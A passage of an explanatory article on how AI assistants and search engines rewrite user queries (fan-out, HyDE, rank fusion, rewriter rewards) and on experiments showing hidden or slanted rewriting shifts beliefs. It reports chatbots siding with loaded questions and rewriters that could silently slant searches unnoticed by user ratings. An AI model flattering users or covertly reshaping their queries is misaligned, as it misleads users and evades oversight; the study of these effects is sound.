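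### Searches that strengthen belief in false stories

Leung and Urminsky measured which way beliefs moved, but not whether they became more accurate. For example, if someone correctly believes that Barack Obama was born in the United States, a "broader" search that turns up conspiracy theories is no improvement.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans read popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication, and judged whether they were true. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online first, and measured accuracy by comparing participants' judgments with professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles.

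Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles in all five experiments. In the first four, participants wrongly rated such articles as true 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points more often when they searched, a relative increase of about a fifth. The increase was 6.6 points even in the one that used articles three to six months old, for which fact-checks might have appeared. In the fifth experiment, which verified that participants had searched, the increase was 10.7 points.

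In one experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to "false or misleading".

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their queries and Google's top ten results. Some participants pasted in the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those queries returned at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of this difference is expected, since a search for a headline tends to find the article itself. But when Aslett and colleagues excluded the original article from the results, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

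A single word in a query could affect whether a search returned an unreliable site. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries that contained "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that contained "famine" without "engineered" before it did. Reliable outlets rarely use the phrase "engineered famine", so a search for it mostly finds the sites that do. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject or phrase on which a search engine has little credible material to return.

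Copied headlines made up only about 9% of queries, so at the rates above, roughly three-quarters of the queries that returned an unreliable site were worded some other way. The experiment also didn't assign queries at random. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in headlines, and they may have been easier to mislead for other reasons. Aslett and colleagues found no increase in false belief among people who saw only very reliable sites, which is consistent with the idea that the pages caused the increase but doesn't prove it.

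Searching often increased belief in true articles as well. In the fifth experiment, the share of true articles that people rated as true rose by 15 points, a larger rise than for false articles. Since people encounter far more true news than false, a habit of checking could improve their judgment overall. The increase was mainly for true stories from little-known or low-quality outlets, and it was smaller or absent in experiments where people had already judged a true article once.

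Other evidence is more favourable to searching. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that online searches reduced belief in misinformation on average, even when the researchers told people to look for confirmation of their view. Belief fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to look for confirmation. Perhaps good corrections of this misinformation were easy to find, whereas many of the stories that Aslett and colleagues used were only days old. Although the searches reduced false belief, they also made participants feel more negatively about South Korea and about Zainichi Koreans, people of Korean origin who live in Japan.

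### One-sided questions in chat search

People phrase questions differently for a chatbot than for a search engine, which may affect how much of their opinion they include. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research one of three contested policies, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. The researchers randomly assigned each person a conventional search page, a chat system based on GPT-4, or the same chat system with links to its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents, with nearly equal numbers for and against.

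Sharma and colleagues measured one-sidedness by subtracting the percentage of a person's queries that leaned against their existing view from the percentage that leaned towards it. The average was 1.5 points with conventional search, 15.0 with chat and 16.2 with chat that linked to its sources. Chat users ran about 3.5 queries each, so this comes to roughly half an extra one-sided query per person. The links made no detectable difference.

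The researchers suggest that people were more talkative and expressive with the chatbot. One participant complained that American colleges are overpriced and greedy before asking the question. But the two systems also searched differently. The conventional search page matched words by their sound, while the chat system matched passages by meaning and then summarized them. The fairly crude search page may have discouraged people from writing full, opinionated questions, so the gap might be smaller with a modern search engine.

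The extra one-sided questions did not make people's stated opinions more extreme. Average opinions moved by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale in every group, and all three groups wrote about equally one-sided essays. But when people read two new articles afterwards, chat users agreed with the one on their own side about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used conventional search. Chat users also had a larger gap in trust between the articles, though this was clearly significant only for the version with sources. The experiment is good evidence that chat affected the questions people asked, but the evidence that it affected their views is mixed.

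In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people and gave some a chat system slanted to agree with their view and others one slanted to disagree. They compared both groups with the 75 people who had used the neutral chat system in the first experiment.

| Chat system | Excess of queries favouring the person's own view | Shift towards a stronger version of that view (six-point scale) |
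|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the person | 42.9 points | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 0.00 |
| Disagreed with the person | 12.3 points | 0.08 |

People who talked to an agreeable system asked far more one-sided questions. Influence therefore runs in both directions, since a slanted answer can lead a person to write a more slanted query next. Opinions moved much less, and the difference between the agreeable and neutral systems narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group also came from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the other two groups. This weakness doesn't affect the comparison between the agreeable and disagreeable systems, where the difference in queries was just as striking.

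Participants hardly noticed the agreeable system's slant and rated it about as neutral as the neutral system, whereas those given the disagreeable system recognized that it leaned against their views. The disagreeable system did not make people's questions more balanced, which suggests that simply arguing with users is not a good way to broaden their searches.

These participants were using chat search when it was new, and habits may have changed. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, had 450 people use ChatGPT for decisions on topics such as diet and public safety. Experienced search engine users wrote structured, less conversational prompts and rarely revised them. Frequent ChatGPT users hedged less and adjusted their approach more often. The study did not measure whether the prompts were one-sided, but its results make it doubtful that a single figure for chat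 users applies to everyone.

### How chatbots answer loaded questions

An assistant sees the user's request when it writes the answer, so a loaded question can slant the answer even if the search was balanced. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving eight language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials. They kept the summaries the same and asked a positive and a negative version of each question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion.

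When a model answered the same positive question twice, its conclusions matched 76.2% of the time on average. When one question was positive and the other negative, they matched 72.0% of the time. The wording had an effect, but it was much smaller than the models' ordinary inconsistency. The effect was larger in longer conversations, in which the simulated patient mentioned a friend's experience and then asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe or dangerous.

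In the caffeine test, people who saw identical pages after different queries reached similar beliefs, but the models that received identical documents with different questions reached slightly different conclusions. Broadening an assistant's searches would not remove this second source of slant, because the loaded question would still be part of the model's input when it wrote its answer.

Asking a model for one side of an argument shifts its answer much more than stating an opinion does. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts that began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that the French Revolution harmed society overall", and required a yes-or-no answer. When the prompt only stated the belief, models sided with it in 43 to 57% of responses, depending on the topic, compared with the 50% expected if the statement had no influence.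 When the prompt also asked for reasons either supporting or challenging the belief, models answered in the requested direction in 63 to 84% of responses.

This happened with settled facts too. The models went along with the request in 75% of responses about whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, and some justified a "no" by citing triangles on curved surfaces. But a user who asks for the case against a belief may simply want to hear it. A query such as "caffeine health risks" is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from someone who assumes caffeine is harmful or from someone who has read about the benefits and now wants to know the risks.

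Models can also fail on much subtler changes. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more than 54,000 questions drawn from 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one, a person wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. A model that answers "yes" to "Is this a courts question?" should answer "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?", but in this example the model answered "yes" to both. Across nine openly available models, the paper found that a model could have high average accuracy and still get every version right in almost no situations. That standard is severe, however, because a model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer all 54 versions of a question correctly only about 6% of the time.

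Working through a problem before answering does not reliably stop a model from accepting a false assumption. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models with this ability gave fewer equivocal answers than versions without it, so when they were wrong, they were more likely to reinforce the false belief. Adas and colleagues found that raising the reasoning setting from medium to high made no consistent difference to how easily a prompt steered the answer.

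These four studies measured what models wrote, not what readers then believed. The effect on readers could be smaller than the effect on the text if readers discount answers that seem too agreeable. But participants in the second experiment by Sharma and colleagues barely noticed when a chat system took their side, so it would be unwise to assume that readers do this.

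## How AI assistants turn a request into searches

When someone asks an AI assistant a question, a language model chooses the search words, whereas in the caffeine experiments a participant or a researcher chose them. Researchers have published and tested several methods for doing this, but companies reveal much less about the methods their products use.

### What search engines did before

Besides correcting spelling, search engines have long matched synonyms, so a search for "heart attack" can find pages that only mention "myocardial infarction". They usually show a notice such as "Showing results for" when they correct spelling automatically, but they normally don't show one when they match synonyms.

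Some systems also add words to the query. They run the original query, treat the top few results as relevant, and search again with distinctive words from those results added. If the first results are irrelevant, the added words reinforce the error, a problem that *CeQe* (2026) calls query drift. For example, someone who searched for "coffee heart" to learn how coffee affects the heart, but got pages about latte art, would get more of those pages from the second search.

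These older methods mostly keep the user's words, whereas a language model can replace all of them.

### From one message to a set of queries

*Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) describes the process as three functions:

Q = W(q)

D = T(Q)

a = R(q, D)

A rewriter turns the user's question into a set of search queries. A retriever returns documents for those queries, and a language model uses them to write the answer. The model also receives the original question, including any loaded wording.

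A commercial assistant has more to work with than the question, so its first step is closer to this:

Q = W(m, c, s, l, i)

Here m is the current message, c the earlier conversation, s the stored memory, l the user's location and i the instructions from the operator, the company that runs the assistant. Two people who type the same message can therefore trigger different searches. Users may have forgotten what is in the memory, and they rarely see the operator's instructions.

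The set Q can also be empty if the model decides not to search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 real prompts and found that ChatGPT searched for only 20 of them. It searched for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. If that pattern holds, ChatGPT would usually answer the coffee question from its training alone. But the sample is small, covers four industries and comes from a company that sells brand-visibility services.

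Products also differ in how readily they search. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent 4,706 queries to several systems in September 2025. GPT-4o with optional search drew on less than one web page per query on average, while Perplexity's Sonar drew on 14. GPT-4o correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching once. But when the researchers asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it wrongly reported that he was alive. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, but every assistant with optional search still has to choose whether to search.

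### Making a follow-up question self-contained

People leave a lot out of follow-up questions. After asking about coffee and the heart, someone might type "What about decaf?", which is nearly useless as a search query. The rewriter has to fill in the missing subject from the conversation.

Early query rewriters learned from examples that people had written, such as those in *Can You Unpack That?*, a 2019 paper by Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber. But people tend to write for other readers, and a sentence that reads well may not work well as a search query. *ConvSearch-R1* (2025) therefore uses no human examples and trains its rewriter on the search results that each rewrite produces.

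Some silent rewriting of the user's messages is nearly essential for search in a chat. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriters on a set of conversations that often change topic. When the system searched with the user's latest message as typed, the right passage appeared in the top ten results only 4% of the time. With the best rewriters, it appeared about 60% of the time.

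Even so, filling in a missing subject can add an assumption. "Decaf coffee heart health" is a fair reading of the follow-up, but "Is decaf less harmful to the heart than coffee" presupposes that coffee harms the heart, which the user had only asked about.

### Rewriting for better retrieval

A complete question may still use the wrong vocabulary. A patient might write "heart flutters" where medical pages use "atrial fibrillation". To close this gap, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, proposed rewriting the question before the search. They prompted a language model to identify the knowledge each question required and write search queries for it. They then ran the queries on Bing and gave the results to ChatGPT along with the original question. Rewriting consistently improved the answers on their question sets. *Read the Docs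 Before Rewriting* extends the idea to specialist fields by first training the rewriter on documents from the field, so that it learns their terms.

Rewriting a query can also reduce bias in the search system itself. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) measured how strongly retrievers favour certain kinds of text regardless of relevance. Simple rewriting cut one such bias, concerning repeated terms, by 54%. Searching with the user's own words can therefore give more biased results than searching with a rewritten query.

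When an assistant replaces a user's words with different terms, it may also change the subject of the search. Searching for "caffeine atrial fibrillation" would find better medical sources than "coffee heart flutters", but it would limit the search to one disorder, and the user may have a different one.

### Searching with a hypothetical answer

Many search systems compare meanings instead of matching words. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A short question often doesn't resemble the pages that answer it, so Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, proposed a method called HyDE:

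1. A language model writes a paragraph that answers the question.
2. The system converts the paragraph into an embedding.
3. It retrieves the real documents whose embeddings are closest.

The paragraph that HyDE generates may contain false details, but Gao and colleagues expected that converting it into a vector would filter most of them out. On one set of web searches, HyDE raised a standard ranking score from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100. Gao and colleagues assumed that the question is unambiguous and left ambiguous ones to later research.

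The question "Is coffee bad for my heart?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on who is asking and how much coffee they drink. With HyDE, the model writes a paragraph guessing the answer before it has any evidence, then searches for pages similar to that paragraph. If the paragraph states that moderate coffee drinking is safe for most adults, the search favors pages about moderate coffee drinking in the general adult population. Embeddings tend to capture topic better than stance, so pages that disagree may still rank well, but a page about coffee and severe hypertension could drop out of the results.

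Later tests suggest that HyDE works best when the model already knows the answer. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) used HyDE to find evidence for fact-checking. On one set of claims, ordinary search found 26.8% of the relevant evidence in its top five results. HyDE found 40.0% when the model's paragraph already contained a statement that the evidence supported, but only 23.4% when it didn't. The comparison is imperfect, because claims the model knows little about may be harder for any search. Still, HyDE looks weakest when the model doesn't know the answer, which is when people most need a search. Research summarized in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (2026) also found that generated text can add noise and names of things that don't exist.

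Yes-or-no questions seem particularly risky. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, tested HyDE on 618 yes-or-no biomedical questions, with three models writing the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 51.3% with one model but fell with the other two, from 60.5% to 42.2% and from 74.3% to 48.4%.

Their own method generates two hypothetical texts, one for the likely correct answer (H⁺) and one for the most plausible wrong answer (H⁻). It then scores each document d by its similarity to both:

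S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ · sim(d, H⁻)

The weight λ sets how heavily the system penalizes documents that resemble the wrong answer. This method was more accurate than HyDE with all three models, reaching 80.7% accuracy with the third. The penalty removes distractions when an exam question has one right answer, but on a contested question it would rank counter-evidence lower whenever the model's first guess was mistaken.

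A simple precaution is to keep the user's words in part of the search. The system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) uses the hypothetical answer for its embedding search but runs the original question in a parallel keyword search.

### Splitting one request into several queries

Query fan-out replaces a single query with several. In *RAG-Fusion*, Rackauckas (2024) describes building a chatbot that does this for the chip maker Infineon. In one example, the request "Tell me about MEMs microphones" leads to queries about what the microphones are, how they work, their advantages, and which ones to buy. None covers disadvantages, although the user's request was neutral. Rackauckas judged the chatbot's answers accurate and comprehensive overall, but some strayed off topic when the generated queries were not close enough to the original query.

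The coffee question could fan out as follows. The queries are invented, and bold type marks every word that the user did not supply.

| Query | What the added words do |
|---|---|
| coffee heart **health research 2026** | Ask for research and favour recent pages |
| coffee heart **attack risk** | Name one outcome and presume harm |
| **caffeine atrial fibrillation** | Replace the drink with a chemical and the heart with one disorder |
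| coffee **high blood pressure** | Add a condition the user may not have |
| coffee heart **American Heart Association** | Choose an authority |

The assistant added 14 of the 21 words in these queries and dropped the user's words "bad" and "my". Without "bad", some of the queries are more neutral than the question, while "attack risk" makes another more alarming. Most of the additions are reasonable, and a doctor might search in much the same way, but each one narrows the search in a direction the user didn't choose.

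Additions like these are common in real products. Seer Interactive's *Gemini 3 Query Fan-Outs* reports that, in a sample from Google's Gemini 3, 21.3% of fan-out queries contained a year and 26.4% contained a brand name. The queries averaged 6.7 words, and 95% had a recorded monthly search volume of zero, so people hardly ever type them. Seer is a marketing agency, and its sample may contain more shopping questions than usual.

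The operator's instructions affect how much rewriting a question changes the search results. In *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) tested three sets of instructions for rewriting support questions at Dell. Each set produced one rewrite per question. The top ten results for the original question and its rewrite shared about three documents under cautious instructions, but only about one under instructions that encouraged more variety. The average Jaccard index, the measure of overlap introduced earlier, fell from 0.28 to about 0.09.

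### Merging the results

After a fan-out, the system has several ranked lists and needs one. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced. Each page d gets a score from every list r that contains it, and the system adds the scores up:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d in list r)

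The constant k is usually 60. First place in a list then adds 1/61 to a result's score and tenth place adds 1/70, only about 13% less, which keeps a single list from dominating. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot test and found that the exact value mattered little.

Suppose that each coffee query returns ten pages, and that three of the pages rank as follows:

| Page | Rank in each list | Score |
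|---|---|---|
| Study of people with severe hypertension | 9th for "coffee heart attack risk", 6th for "coffee high blood pressure" | 1/69 + 1/66 = 0.0296 |
| Overview of coffee and heart health | 1st for "coffee heart health research 2026" | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Article on atrial fibrillation | 2nd for "caffeine atrial fibrillation" | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The hypertension study has the highest combined score by a wide margin, although it isn't near the top of any list. With lists of ten pages and k = 60, a page that appears in two lists always outscores a page that appears in one, because even two tenth places (2/70) are worth more than one first place (1/61). With up to seven lists, a page that appears in more of them always scores higher, whatever its position in each.

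Fusion therefore works much like a vote among the queries. If the rewriter writes two queries about harm and one neutral query, pages about harm get two chances to collect votes. If the overview also came third for "coffee heart American Heart Association", its score would rise to 0.0323, putting it first. The rewriter can thus influence the final order without changing the ranking formula. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), an engineering assistant, merges results from the original query and three rewrites, so the user's own words get one vote in four.

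Cormack and colleagues developed the formula to combine results from different search systems answering the same query. Agreement between separately built systems is decent evidence that a page is relevant. Five queries from one language model may share the same assumption, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence.

The Dell experiment suggests that the wording used to re-score the merged results matters even more. Medrano and colleagues scored the results for relevance, once against the user's question and once against the AI's rewrite. With the user's question, the right article came first 29.6% of the time, about as often as with no fan-out. With the rewrite, it came first only 8 to 16% of the time. Fan-out put the right article in the top ten 44 to 48% of the time, compared with 50 to 51% without it. The test used only 115 synthetic questions, each based on a known support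 article, so fan-out may do better on broad questions with no single right page.

### Searching again after the first results

A simple fan-out can run all its queries at once, whereas an agent uses the results of each search to decide what to search for next. In ReAct, an influential early version published by Yao and colleagues in 2023, a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching. The BIT.UA team used a more recent example, Context-1, to split biomedical questions into smaller queries, judge the documents and refine the search over several rounds.

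Coelho and colleagues built an agent that can use most of the methods above. At each step, it can make the question self-contained, rephrase it, write a hypothetical answer or stop, with a limit of five searches. The researchers didn't set the order, but after training, the agent always began by making the question self-contained and usually finished with a hypothetical answer. On the conversations that often change topic, it averaged 4.9 searches per question, but most of the improvement came in the first three.

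The agent's later queries depended heavily on the earlier results. When Coelho and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with passages from an unrelated question, the ranking score fell from 40.6 to 25.3. This dependence helps when the first results are good, because the agent picks up the terms that experts use. Its instructions are to adopt the exact terminology it finds.

The same habit could make poor early results worse. Aslett and colleagues found that most searches containing the phrase "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site. An agent that came across this phrase in its first results could copy it into the next query, much as older systems' queries drifted towards the words in their top results. An agent could also detect that its results were one-sided and search for the other side, but its instructions or training would have to prompt it to do so.

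### How developers train a rewriter

A developer can instruct a general language model to write queries. Training a model specifically for the task is harder because, as *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023) points out, the rewriting step has no training signal of its own, so developers score the results of later steps instead.

Ma and colleagues started by having a large model write queries for questions with known answers. They kept the queries that led to correct answers and trained a smaller model to imitate them. Next they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. For questions with short factual answers, the reward was:

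R = EM + λ₁F₁ + λ₂Hit − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- EM is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer.
- F₁ gives partial credit for words in common.
- Hit is +1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't.
- The KL term measures how far the rewriter π has moved from its starting version π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much F₁ and Hit count.

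Other developers reward different outcomes. *MaFeRw* (2024) combines several kinds of feedback, while *ConvSearch-R1* and Coelho et al. base the reward only on where the right passage ranks in the results. Their reward falls from 2 points for first place to 1 point for tenth, then to zero at 100th place and beyond.

None of these rewards directly measures whether the query keeps the user's viewpoint or emphasis. If "coffee and heart health" and "coffee heart risks" both put the right passage second, both score about 1.89 points under the ranking scheme, so the reward doesn't favor the neutral query. The KL term in Ma and colleagues' formula doesn't help either, because it penalizes departures from the rewriter's earlier behaviour, not from the user's meaning. If the starting version tended to add "risks", the penalty would discourage changing that.

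The reward can even favour slanted queries. If the training data listed the hypertension study as the right passage for the coffee question, the query "coffee heart risks" might rank it first and earn 2 points, while "coffee and heart health" might rank it 12th and earn just under 1. Over many such examples, the rewriter would learn to write queries about risks.

With these methods, a query that badly misrepresents the question will usually miss the right passage and receive little reward. This protects the user's meaning fairly well when a question has one clear answer, such as a release date, but much less well when several answers are defensible, because training rewards only the answer in the dataset. These are research systems, and OpenAI and Google may train their rewriters differently.

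### What ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode do

In OpenAI's examples of query rewriting, ChatGPT adds words that the user didn't supply. In the first query of the earlier biotech example, it adds "immunotherapy" and a year to the researcher's question and drops "cancer". In another, a user asks for good restaurants nearby, and ChatGPT searches for "top restaurants San Francisco" because it inferred the city from the user's internet address.

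Google says only that AI Mode's fan-out issues "a multitude of queries" on subtopics of the question. Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* reports that Google also uses fan-out in its Deep Search feature and in some AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Robby Stein, a vice president for Google Search, has given the example of a user asking for things to do in Nashville with a group. The system might search for restaurants, bars and things to do with children, although the user hasn't mentioned children.

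The search-marketing blog post *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks* describes messages its author recorded between ChatGPT and the browser in August 2026. For a question about the best AI live chat software, ChatGPT's queries included "Zendesk AI agents pricing 2026" and similar ones for Intercom and Gorgias. ChatGPT had apparently chosen brands to investigate before it retrieved anything.

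The recorded searches also included settings separate from the query text. Some named a single website to search. Most had a number that the author interprets as the maximum age of results in days: 2 for a stock price, 30 for software prices and 365 for a search of Reddit. If that is right, rewriting a request now involves choosing how recent a page must be and where it comes from, as well as the search words. The evidence comes from one account and eight questions, and OpenAI has not confirmed what the number means.

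The main products differ in how much of this they show:

| Product | What the company says it does | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | Rewrites a request into one or more queries and may search again | Citations and a Sources list. OpenAI's help page, as of November 2026, describes no way to view the queries |
| Google AI Mode | Splits a question into subtopics and runs many queries | Links to web pages. Google's October 2025 description mentions no way to view the queries |
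| Microsoft Copilot | Turns a prompt into a short Bing query | The exact query, through the Sources button under a chat answer |

LLMrefs, a company that makes tools for search marketers, notes that ChatGPT displays its sources but not its exact search queries, though determined users can still find the queries in the data sent to their browser. *ChatGPT Query Viewer*, a free add-on from the Chrome Web Store, puts a "Search Queries" button under the answers.

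Such tools depend on a data format that OpenAI can change at any time. Between 16 and 20 August 2026, the field that listed the queries disappeared, and the blogger's add-on could no longer display queries from new conversations. The list of sources is a poor substitute for the queries. In the live chat conversation, 84 of the 221 results ChatGPT retrieved were Reddit threads, and at least one of its queries had searched Reddit specifically, but the answer cited none of those threads.

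## What happens when the query is changed without the user knowing

To test silent reformulation directly, researchers have to let people write their own query and then run a different one without telling them. Leung and Urminsky built a search page that did this. Participants typed whatever they liked, but the page sent Google a query the researchers had chosen, which determined the ten results that appeared.

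### Replacing a query with a one-sided one

In one experiment, 674 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a query about it. Whatever they wrote, the page randomly showed each person Google's top results for either the "health benefits" or the "health risks" of that food. Someone who typed "is oat milk good for you" might have seen the results for "oat milk health risks". On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more favourable, people who saw the benefits results rated their food 4.30 on average, and people who saw the risks results rated theirs 3.62.

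The paper gives the size of this difference as d = 1.97, which can't be right. With a gap of only 0.68 points, it would require a standard deviation of about 0.35, meaning that nearly everyone in a group gave almost the same rating to a wide range of foods. The paper also reports a t statistic, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard error of that gap. When two groups are about equal in size, t converts to d like this:

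d ≈ 2t / √df

Here df is the number of participants minus two. With t = 4.51 and df = 672:

d ≈ (2 × 4.51) / √672 = 9.02 / 25.9 = 0.35

The printed figure of 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, since 0.68 divided by 0.35 is about 1.95. Leung and Urminsky seem to make the same mistake when they exclude the 11% of participants who said they had searched to confirm a belief. The printed d for that analysis is 1.93, but the t statistic again implies about 0.35. With a d of 0.35, a random person from the benefits group has a more favourable view than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 92% for a d of 1.97.

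The hidden swap changed beliefs much less than the opposite caffeine queries that researchers openly assigned, which produced a 1.55-point gap. This difference may have nothing to do with secrecy, since participants picked their own foods, and for many foods the "risks" results may be fairly reassuring. None of these experiments compared a hidden swap with an announced one, so they show that hidden rewriting can change beliefs but not whether hiding it makes the effect larger or smaller.

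### Replacing a query with a broader one

A rewrite can also broaden a search. In another experiment, 333 people researched caffeine using their own queries, and each saw one of four sets of results: for their own query, for caffeine's health benefits, for its risks, or for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Beliefs about caffeine were most favourable after the benefits results, less so after the broad results, and most negative after the risks results and, less predictably, the results for people's own queries. The F statistic of 10.19 implies that the choice of results accounted for about 8.5% of the variation in beliefs.

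Most of these people were probably not looking for evidence of harm, since only about a quarter of the caffeine queries in the earlier experiment leaned positive or negative. The slant more likely came from the search results. Leung and Urminsky found that Google's results for the most common caffeine queries were more one-sided than its results for the broad query, mostly on the negative side. So a fairly neutral query can return slanted results, and replacing the query can correct the slant.

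The researchers then turned to a topic with political overtones, inspired by criticism of President Biden's age. They told 770 people about a debate over whether younger or older people make better leaders, and asked them to search for how thinking abilities change with age. They left Biden out of the instructions to avoid partisan reactions. On a scale where higher was more positive, people who saw results for their own query rated the effect of age at 3.28 on average, while those who saw a mixture of positive and negative perspectives rated it at 3.88.

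A milder version, tested with 193 people researching caffeine, showed some of them a list that alternated between results for their own query and results for the broad one. This resembles a query fan-out in which one of the two queries is the user's own. The group with the mixed list averaged 4.72, compared with 4.22 for the group that saw only results for their own queries.

In a further experiment, Leung and Urminsky changed a chatbot's hidden instructions but not the query. They had 793 people ask it how age affects mental abilities. They instructed a narrow version to give the most relevant and accurate answer in bullet points, and a broad version to give a balanced view with pros and cons and several perspectives. Both kept their answers to about 250 words. Beliefs averaged 3.40 after the narrow answers and 3.98 after the broad ones.

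The formula above puts four of the five experiments on one scale. The fifth, the caffeine experiment with four sets of results, is missing because its F statistic doesn't give the gap between any two groups.

| What the system did unseen | Participants | Average beliefs | d | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for a food's risks or its benefits | 674 | 3.62 and 4.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
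| Kept the query on age, or showed balanced results | 770 | 3.28 and 3.88 | 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.56 |
| Kept the caffeine query, or mixed in broad results | 193 | 4.22 and 4.72 | 0.31 | 0.02 to 0.59 |
| Told a chatbot to answer narrowly or broadly | 793 | 3.40 and 3.98 | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

These effects are between small and medium by the usual rule of thumb. They are also close to the 0.45 difference between an openly assigned benefits query and a balanced one, which supports using 0.45 rather than 1.08 as a guide to what rewriting might do.

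### Why satisfaction ratings would not reveal a swap

Participants in all five experiments also rated how useful and relevant the results or answers were, and Leung and Urminsky detected no difference between the groups. In the search experiment on age, people who saw the balanced results rated them about as useful (p = 0.38) and relevant (p = 0.29) as people who saw results for their own queries rated theirs. With 770 participants, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.20, so any loss of satisfaction was probably small. The four-way caffeine experiment had far fewer people in each group and could have missed a drop twice that size.

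The food experiment is more worrying because the swap was one-sided. People gave similar ratings whether the results came from a hidden search for risks or for benefits. One reason may be that both lists were about the right food. Each person also saw only one list and had nothing to compare it with. People seem to take "relevant" to mean "on the subject I asked about", and a slanted list can easily meet that standard.

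A company that monitors its assistant through user ratings could therefore miss a rewriter that biases searches in one direction, deliberately or accidentally. The same finding also suggests that a company could broaden searches without annoying its users, though whether it should do so in secret is a separate question.

The ratings don't directly test whether anyone noticed. Leung and Urminsky had told people in the food experiment that the search engine was a beta version, so some may have seen that the results didn't fit and blamed unfinished software. They also excluded people whose entry in the search page didn't match the query they had written down, which could have removed someone who saw odd results and tried different words. Exclusions of all kinds removed 127 of 801 people from the food experiment and 232 of 1,002 from the search experiment on age. The differences in belief remained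 significant with everyone included.

### Whether broader results lead to better beliefs

Leung and Urminsky conclude that broader results promote "belief updating", meaning that people become less tied to what they thought before. The hidden-query experiments support this only indirectly, because they compare average beliefs after the search. Suppose half the participants had typed "caffeine risks" and half "caffeine benefits". Broad results would have pulled both groups towards the middle, and the average might not have moved. It moved in the real experiments because people's own queries had, on balance, led to more negative pages. The better evidence for updating comes from the experiment in which the researchers measured beliefs before and after and openly told half the participants to run a broad query, though the effect was modest.

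These experiments did not measure accuracy either, and the right rating for age is hard to say, since some mental abilities decline while others, such as vocabulary, hold up well. In the chatbot experiment, part of the rise from 3.40 to 3.98 could reflect false balance, because a request for pros and cons produces some pros even when the evidence is mostly unfavourable. Only the narrow version's instructions asked for accuracy.

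Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that where misinformation is common, broadening queries would expose some users to more of it and others to less, depending on what they had typed. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching raised belief in false articles as well as true ones, which gives some reason to take that risk seriously. According to Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, Leung's team is now moving into more politically charged subjects, and Leung says the team still has to work out when broadening could increase exposure to inaccurate content.

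The experiment with the alternating list needs particular caution. Leung and Urminsky had preregistered it, but the connection to Google failed during data collection, so they could not recruit as many people as planned and no longer count the study as preregistered. Its p-value was 0.036, and its range in the table nearly reaches zero. This is unfortunate, because mixing broad results into a user's own is probably the most practical of the designs.

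### Rewriting in a commercial assistant

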